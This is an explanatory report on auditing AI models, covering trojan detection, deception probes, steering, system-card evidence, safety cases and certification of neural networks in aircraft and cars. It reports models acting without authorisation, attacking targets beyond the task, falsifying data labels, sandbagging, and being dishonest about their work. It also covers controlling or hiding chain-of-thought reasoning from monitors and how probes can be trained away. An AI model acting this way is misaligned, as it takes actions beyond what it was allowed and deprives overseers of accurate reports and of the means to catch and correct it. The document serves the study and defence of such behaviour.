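*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programs mostly used one of two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and trojaned models without running them. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that activates the trojan. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when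 the auditor has clean and trojaned examples to learn from.

One team's trojan detector counted how many weights fell into each range of sizes, so reordering the hidden units couldn't affect its output. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random trojaned model higher than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.98 on agents trained to play a simple game, 0.88 on one set of object detectors, and only 0.68 on a set of image classifiers. A variant that used inputs meant to contain triggers reached 0.90 on the same image classifiers, but an auditor may not have such inputs.

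*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents an even simpler method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. The method puts all of a model's weights in one list and looks for a weighted sum of them that separates trojaned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues report that it worked well in most of the rounds they tested.

A unit's position in a network is arbitrary, but most of the models in these rounds started as copies of the same published networks and then received further training, so their units probably stayed in roughly the same places. For networks that start from different random weights, the method can sort the weights in each table by size. This removes the effect of the order of the units but also discards the information about which connection each weight belongs to.

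These detectors can be accurate without providing any explanation. They learn what trojaned weights look like from labelled examples, and an auditor may have no examples of a new attacker's work. Their good scores do not contradict the undetectability theorems, which concern backdoors hidden with cryptographic methods.

TrojAI also tested whether researchers could detect when a known trojan was active from a language model's activations. They fitted linear probes to trojans in 40 models, using inputs with and without the trigger, and took the best layer for each trojan. The AUC averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 when the model was trained to produce the attacker's phrase immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text.

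A test with sparse autoencoders was less successful. The researchers trained them on a smaller language model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully", and on a clean version of that model. In several layers, inputs with and without the trigger shared fewer features in the trojaned model than in the clean one, as expected if the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature. But the same difference appeared when the researchers compared harmless inputs with each other. The difference was therefore not good evidence of a trojan feature, though without this control the researchers could have reported it as such.

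Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. There are too many possible inputs to search for a trigger, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

An auditor could also give the weights to a general-purpose language model and ask what the network does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude received all the weights as text but could not run the network, write code or use a calculator.

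Claude correctly recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small images, and noticed that the output weights separated vehicles from animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the vehicle group, but it named the classes as if they were in their usual order. It took the aeroplane output for the bird output, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

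An unfamiliar dataset led to a similar mistake. One network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, and Claude found a feature that responded to green and favoured a particular output. The output stood for trees, but Claude concluded that it stood for frogs, and was 70% confident that the images showed animals. Claude's arithmetic was often correct, but it seems to have taken the meanings from datasets it remembered.

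Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models tools for analysing the weights numerically. In its ten reading tasks, the language models were not allowed to run the network. The tasks included working out what environment a network had trained in and what idea a model had learned from extra training. The benchmark also reorders hidden units and uses new random starting weights, so the language models can't rely on remembered positions.

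OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on reading, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. These scores are lower bounds because the benchmark counted any run it flagged for possible rule-breaking as zero until someone reviewed it. They are good evidence that language models can extract some facts from weights with suitable tools, but most of these facts are far simpler than whether a model is safe.

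Another group of tasks is closer to the problem in the sandbagging game. The language model had to inspect a network's weights and decide whether a missing ability was blocked, so that a small edit could restore it, or had never been there. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.260. Ahmed also describes an earlier experiment by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), but could when it also saw the models' attention patterns.

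### From planted traits to unplanned ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model still don't know everything else it contains. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the oddities that Llama already had, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit for it. TrojAI researchers found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. Flagging such a model is scored as a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real weakness.

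Planted traits may be easier to find than unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to research showing that brief training on a narrow subject changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations. A trait that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

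Planted traits may also be harder to find than traits that arise by accident, which nobody would be trying to disguise. The team that made Cedar trained it to be indistinguishable from a weaker model. Cedar also had no need to reason about sandbagging, whereas a model that worked out for itself that it should sandbag might write down its reasoning where a monitor could read it.

It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, because even small changes in how traits were planted made a big difference to the results. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools for the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. A success rate measured on one kind of planted trait therefore doesn't carry over to another kind, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for unplanned traits.

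Specific failures are more likely to carry over. A deception probe that reacts to double negatives could do so in any model that uses them, whether or not anyone planted the habit. There is also some direct evidence that tools built for planted traits can find unplanned ones. Reese and colleagues say that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix natural flaws. A stronger test would use an ordinary model in which a developer had already found a fault by other means, and check whether auditors who hadn't heard of the fault could find it.

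## Audits of released language models

Auditors of a new model have no known answers to check their findings against, and they have to judge the model before anyone knows how it will behave in use, sometimes within days. The company then publishes a *system card*, a report on its own tests and those of outside evaluators. In system cards from 2026, most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests and the chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI also use activations, but mainly to explain behaviour they have already seen or to decide which activity to examine more closely.

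### From activations to an alarm

The simplest of these internal methods is the linear probe, which the auditors in the sandbagging game also used. To build one that detects deception, an auditor takes four steps:

- Collect texts in which the model deceives someone and texts in which it is honest, and label each one.
- Run the model on every text and save the activations from one layer.
- Find weights that make the weighted sum of these activations high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones.
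- Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, and measure its errors on texts that played no part in the fitting.

A real layer has thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose they average (1, 2) on honest texts and (3, 1) on deceptive ones. The difference between the averages, (2, −1), is a simple choice of weights and gives the score

s = 2·a1 − a2.

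The average honest text scores 0 and the average deceptive text scores 5, so the auditor might put the threshold halfway, at 2.5. A new text with activations (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5 and raises an alarm.

The probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not it relates to deception. If the deceptive texts are also more formal, the probe may detect formal writing instead of deception.

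When misbehaviour is rare, most of a good probe's alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a backdoor scanner. Suppose 60 of 100,000 coding tasks involve serious misbehaviour, and a probe detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It detects 54 real cases and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct. With a higher threshold, it might detect 60% of the real cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. It would then raise only 100 false alarms, but it would detect 36 real cases and miss 24.

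Checking every token makes false alarms more likely. If each token has a one in a million chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless task of 10,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of raising at least one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system built in stages, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. The classifiers may not be linear probes, but they face the same trade-off between catching real cases and raising false alarms. Suppose the investigators keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. The first probe's 54 real cases and 999 false alarms would then fall to about 49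 and 10, so about five in six of the remaining alarms would be real.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the model. Most of this probably comes from the investigators, since a linear probe on 4,096 activations needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions.

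### Suppressing awareness of a test

A probe can show that the activations contain some piece of information, but the model may not use it. To find out, an auditor can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which is called *steering*. In the example above, the auditor could remove whatever the probe measures by subtracting the right multiple of the weights:

(2.5, 1.5) − 0.7·(2, −1) = (1.1, 2.2).

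The new score is 2·1.1 − 2.2 = 0, the same as for an average honest text. If the model now behaves differently, the removed part probably mattered. The auditor should also remove random directions of the same size, because almost any large change to the activations can affect behaviour.

Anthropic has used steering to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for this awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, even when the model had not mentioned it. It then suppressed the relevant representations and checked whether the model behaved differently. This addresses a weakness of behavioural tests, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test.

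Anthropic also suppressed the representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.7, which increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier model. Anthropic rated this moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026. The finding is a reason to distrust a low rate of deception in ordinary tests of the model. It doesn't measure the rate in real use, because people use the model without this suppression.

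### Knowing that an action is wrong

Anthropic also uses evidence from inside a model to interpret particular actions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the output. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way up Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its most capable frontier model to date. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a public summary of these methods. The researchers found the features that mattered for a given action by using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature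 were slightly stronger.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, fixing the problem requires different training, whereas better instructions might be enough for a model that didn't know the rule it was breaking.

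However, an active feature labelled "transgression" is weak evidence on its own. The same feature might be active when the model processes a crime novel. The label is someone's interpretation of the texts that activate the feature, and the feature may represent that an action would look wrong without affecting what the model does. Steering would again be a better test.

In that case, the researchers already knew about the reckless actions and used the model's internals to interpret them. Anthropic based its overall comparison with earlier models on behavioural tests, which put Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

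A later change in Anthropic's risk assessment was also based on how models behaved. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

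Developers also use language models to grade other models, and a grader may favour models from its own family. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but for Mythos Preview the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This small difference makes favouritism less of a worry, though two models from the same family could still miss the same problems.

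### A better record from a less readable model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. These findings are not independent, because OpenAI judged Astra mostly by what it did and what it wrote in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes part of its evidence for better alignment from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour with a monitor that judged the chain of thought, but Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information there. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

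Other results make it less likely that this explanation accounts for the whole difference. In a test scored on the models' actions, OpenAI planted an unauthorised target near a very difficult hacking task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that monitors seeing only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although part of that gain came from flaws in the tests.

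Models are getting better at controlling their chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

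OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. This limit is reassuring only if those tasks are easy, and Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

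It is still unclear why Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is better able to work without one. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the greater control, which bears on the earlier question about Astra's recurrent depth. But it does not say the same about the greater ability to work without a chain of thought, and it found that the two increases were correlated.

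Evaluation awareness is another difficulty. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This corrects only for awareness the models wrote down. Anthropic's suppression method could in principle test for awareness they didn't write down.

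OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to monitoring the chain of thought, including monitoring activations. It already uses activation classifiers to find suspicious activity, as described above, but the case for releasing Astra relies on other evidence. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

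### Written arguments before training

A model that misbehaves during training can do damage before its system card exists. In September 2026, after several such incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which Anthropic, following the UK AI Safety Institute, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

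The guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Several senior leaders then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the argument holds, and a new vulnerability that could invalidate it must trigger plans to pause every affected run.

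Like the links that NASA requires, a safety case gives auditors claims to check. Most of these claims are about the process around the model, such as whether its sandbox is secure and whether someone responds to its alarms, so an auditor can verify them without understanding the weights. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

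According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, because training could otherwise teach a model to evade monitoring. The same reasoning applies to probes. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops raising alarms, the model may learn to represent deception differently instead of deceiving less. The probe would then be useless, but the developer could not tell this from the alarm rate.

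By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect problems from the model's reasoning and actions, and this definition does not mention activations.

### What outside evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators get black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, including two with high-volume access to a version with a visible chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that wrong data would cause.

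Without evaluation awareness, zero cases in 20,000 runs would put the true rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. But Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had little time. It also lacked access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with an older model's.

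The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. An auditor who could suppress the belief that the setting was fake could test this directly, but that requires access to the activations.

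Some evaluators review a company's evidence instead of testing the model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's argument that accidentally showing graders the chain of thought during training had not damaged monitorability. The reviewer mostly agreed. Reviewers can catch a bad argument this way, but they depend on the company for the relevant data.

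Outside evaluators have begun to gain access to AI companies' internal systems. OpenAI had earlier given several organisations direct access to a model's chain of thought under security controls. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, in October the AI safety evaluators Redwood Research and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. External tests of the finished model would probably have missed these.

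These arrangements are voluntary, but European law gives a regulator some power to demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (an interface for sending it queries) or by other technical means, including the source code. The article does not mention weights or activations, though "other technical means" could plausibly cover them. It gives no rights to evaluators the Commission has not appointed.

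Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A shared threshold would be hard to enforce if each company measured its own models and outsiders could not check the results.

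### How much internal access is worth

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, is the best-known argument for giving auditors more than query access. They argue that queries alone cannot show why a system fails or how it will behave on other inputs. With white-box access to the model's internals, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, examine activations, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see the training data, the development process and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, a company could let auditors work on its premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without handing over the weights.

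The sandbagging game supports part of this argument. Reading activations did little to help the auditors reach the right verdicts, but training the models let them catch Cedar. An auditor can therefore benefit from white-box access without being able to interpret the weights.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against relying on interpretation. They doubt that anyone can reduce a model with billions of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to understand, since the behaviour of complex systems often has no such explanation. They also point to a decade of methods that looked promising and then proved unreliable or hard to extend. They object to explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards, and favour studying representations spread across many units and identifying which ones track things like honesty. Linear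 probes and steering, which both use a model's activations, are close to what they recommend, so someone can accept their argument and still want auditors to have access to the activations.

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to give high confidence that a powerful model is safe. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several.

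How much an extra safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the others. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A behavioural test and a chain-of-thought monitor can both fail because the model has recognised the test and written nothing about it. A probe might still detect the recognition, because a model that can control its written reasoning may not control its activations as well. That is the best reason to include internal evidence in an audit, even if it is less accurate than the other methods. Auditors could check this by counting how many of the cases missed by other monitors a probe catches, which would be more useful to them than the probe's accuracy on its own.

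So far, decisions against a model have been based on its behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without the user's permission. Internal tests were enough to show both problems, and OpenAI didn't need to explain them in terms of the weights before cancelling the release.

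## Certification of learned components in aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities require more than good test results before they approve software. For the most critical functions, developers must also show that every part of the code serves a recorded purpose and that their tests exercised it. Developers cannot produce this evidence in a useful form for a trained network. So far, authorities have instead examined how developers trained the network and restricted it to functions where a mistake does limited harm.

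### Coverage as a second search for orphans

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, assigns software to one of five levels, A to E, according to how much harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. At level C a failure is "major", for instance because it greatly increases the crew's workload, and at level E it has no effect on safety. At levels A to C, developers must keep two-way links between requirements and code, much as NASA does.

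Developers derive their tests from the requirements instead of from the code. A tool then measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If some lines never ran, usually a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. Coverage is therefore a second way to find orphans, and it doesn't depend on the developers' own records.

At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle, but the programmer may have written "or" instead of "and":

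| Test | On the ground | Throttle at idle | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| 2 | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | no | yes | refuse | allow |
| 4 | yes | no | refuse | allow |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B, but the faulty program passes them too. MC/DC requires tests 1, 3 and 4. Only the first condition changes between tests 1 and 3, and only the second changes between tests 1 and 4. Test 3 or test 4 alone exposes the mistake. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, which is far fewer than the 2^n possible combinations when n is large.

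### Full coverage with the wrong weights

The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. It has few decisions, so a small number of tests will run every line, and coverage would still be 100% if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single test satisfies MC/DC if the activation function is smooth, because the units then contain no branches.

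A ReLU contains a branch, since it is either on or off. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable for ReLU networks because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially. A network with 300 units, like those in ACAS Xu, has up to 2^300 on/off patterns, which is too many to test. But MC/DC applies to one decision at a time and doesn't require every combination of separate decisions. Each ReLU is a decision with one condition, so the tests only have to switch it on once and off once. That makes 600 outcomes for 300 units, and every test produces 300 of them. Covering every unit is therefore easy, but it shows very little.

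A single unit can make the reverse-thrust decision. Let a be 1 if the aircraft is on the ground and b be 1 if the throttle is at idle, with 0 otherwise, and allow reverse thrust if

relu(a + b − 1) > 0.

Changing the constant from −1 to −0.5 turns "and" into "or". Tests 1 and 2 switch the unit on and off in both versions, and both versions pass. The two tests therefore cover the unit fully but miss the mistake that MC/DC caught in the code. In the code, each condition has a name and a tool can check it separately. The unit merges the conditions into one sum, and in a deeper network the terms of that sum are unnamed activations.

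Researchers have nevertheless tried to adapt coverage to networks. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of units that at least one test activates above some threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular classes. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) found that using coverage to guide the search for failures worked less well than using gradients.

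### Evidence about data and training

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists the loss of traceability as one of the gaps in current certification practice.

Cheng and colleagues proposed keeping some structural evidence by linking individual neurons to features instead of code to requirements. They could do this only partially, which is consistent with later work on superposition.

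The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose a different substitute, which it calls *learning assurance*. Aviation Today (2021) quotes its early reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, and that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on data the network has never seen. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that wanted to put neural networks in cockpits. In its current form, summarised by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities, the evidence covers several things:

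- The developer describes the *operational domain*, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, such as the weather, the light and the range of altitudes.
- The data must be correct, properly labelled and representative of those conditions.
- The developer controls and records the configuration, so that the authority knows which data and which training process produced the network.
- Tests on separate data show that the network performs well enough on new cases and when its inputs are disturbed.
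- After approval, the operator monitors the system for declining performance and for changes in the data it receives.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V covers the data and the trained model, and the second covers the version that runs on the aircraft. The developer has to verify both because the rounding errors and quantization described earlier may make the installed network's outputs differ from the trained network's.

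The operational domain partly replaces traceability. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor can no longer show which requirement produced an output, but can show that the output occurred under conditions the developer had declared and tested. This is a much weaker claim, because an output inside the domain can still be wrong.

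The proxy also means that developers must show coverage of operating conditions rather than of code. Suppose a developer describes the domain of an aircraft detector by six conditions with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain. There are 4^6 = 4,096 combinations, so 100 images of each would take about 410,000 images, which a developer could collect. But that total doesn't measure coverage of a seventh condition that nobody listed, such as insects on the lens. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties the domain description must have but gives developers no format or method for writing it.

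According to the essay, EASA still requires "development explainability", a technical account of the system for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. But the agency acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to bound the remaining uncertainty. An account of the internals can add to the other evidence, but no rule specifies what such an account must prove.

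### Rules still in draft

None of EASA's guidance on learned components is binding yet. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, which set general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

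A June 2026 draft extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. Some of these systems will be harder to audit than anything the proposed rules cover, because a network that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled examples for an auditor to check.

The industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is narrower. The seventh draft, from 2025, has three important limits:

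- Developers may use only supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples.
- All learning must take place before the component enters service, so the weights stay fixed in flight.
- The component may not perform a function above level C.

SAE International and EUROCAE attribute the last limit to uncertainty about the new technology. The limit also avoids much of the coverage problem, because level C tests only have to run every statement, which is easy for a network's code. The draft therefore offers no replacement for MC/DC and excludes learned components from the functions that need it. None of the limits concerns the size of the network.

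The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but does not appear to have announced publication yet. A later issue will cover more kinds of machine learning. The first issue leaves out information security, so an auditor worried that a supplier might plant a backdoor will need other guidance.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in use, and it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says that the FAA prefers to build its approach from concrete examples instead of regulating every possibility in advance.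 DO-178C requires developers to account for the implementation line by line, so another speaker in the same piece understates current practice by arguing that engineers already verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the implementation. The dispute is about what to do when developers can't account for the implementation in this way.

Cars are covered by a similar set of documents. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, requires a safety case and recommends MC/DC for the most critical software. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) judged the standards of the time unready for networks that drive a car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of that gap by extending ISO 26262, and a companion standard on hazards that arise without any fault, to AI-based components.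 In a process close to learning assurance, developers are to derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data sets from collection to maintenance, test it, monitor it on the road, and combine the results in an argument that it is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard but must later revise, convert or withdraw.

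### A traffic detector for small aircraft

Daedalean has probably come closest to getting a neural network approved for the cockpit. Its system uses cameras to detect possible hazards in the sky, from birds to helicopters, and warns the pilot of a small aircraft about them. Daedalean says it applied in December 2021 for approval to install the system in existing aircraft. In April 2022 the FAA and EASA each issued a formal document on the application, as both agencies do for technology their rules don't cover.

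Approval has taken longer than planned. Daedalean first expected it in 2023. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected it by early 2025. At the Paris Airshow that June, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both agencies. Daedalean had also helped EASA write the concept of learning assurance, so the first applicant co-wrote the method for judging its own application. An authority regulating a new technology may have no better source of expertise, but this overlap is a reason to want independent review of the first approvals.

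Daedalean planned to certify the detector at level C, with the pilot as the safeguard, still looking out of the window and flying the aircraft. If the network misses a helicopter, the pilot may see it anyway, and if it raises a false alarm, the pilot can glance outside and ignore it. Daedalean also planned a system to guide pilots during landing, again at level C, and a later version, at level B, that would land the aircraft by itself in an emergency. The camera and much of the network might be the same, but giving the system more authority would require stronger evidence and take it outside the scope of the first issue of the industry standard.

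### Different networks from the same data

One objection to learning assurance is that a good development process doesn't establish any property of the network it produces. A developer can have representative data, careful records and good test results and still deliver a network that behaves dangerously in a situation nobody tested.

Cheng and colleagues trained several networks to suggest how a car on a motorway should move, using 84 inputs about the car, the vehicles around it and the road. One requirement was that a network never suggest moving left at high speed when another vehicle is on the left. They first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then used a formal verifier to find the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest in that situation.

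The highest speeds ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all the networks met the requirement. The safest network had 20 units per layer and the least safe had 25, so there was no reason to expect a large difference. For the largest network, with 60 units per layer, the verifier could not find the exact maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Records of the data would have looked the same for every network, and only examining the weights revealed the difference.

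The same objection applies to conventional software, though less strongly. Most of DO-178C also concerns process, but its traceability links let a reviewer check each part of the code against a requirement. The records of a training run describe the network as a whole, so a reviewer can't use them to decide which part to inspect.

### Limiting what the network can do

Certifiers can reply that they don't need to know everything about a component that can do little harm. The simplest way to limit harm is to put ordinary code between the network and the controls. Suppose a network suggests a steering angle s, and the program sends the wheels

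min(5, max(−5, s))

degrees. If the network suggests 40 degrees, the wheels turn 5. An engineer can prove from this one line that the angle never exceeds 5 degrees in either direction. (The code also has to handle the case where the network returns something that isn't a number.) The proof holds for any weights and survives retraining. The requirement traces to a line of code again, and MC/DC works on that line as usual. The structural audit is still there, but it now covers the boundary around the network instead of its inside.

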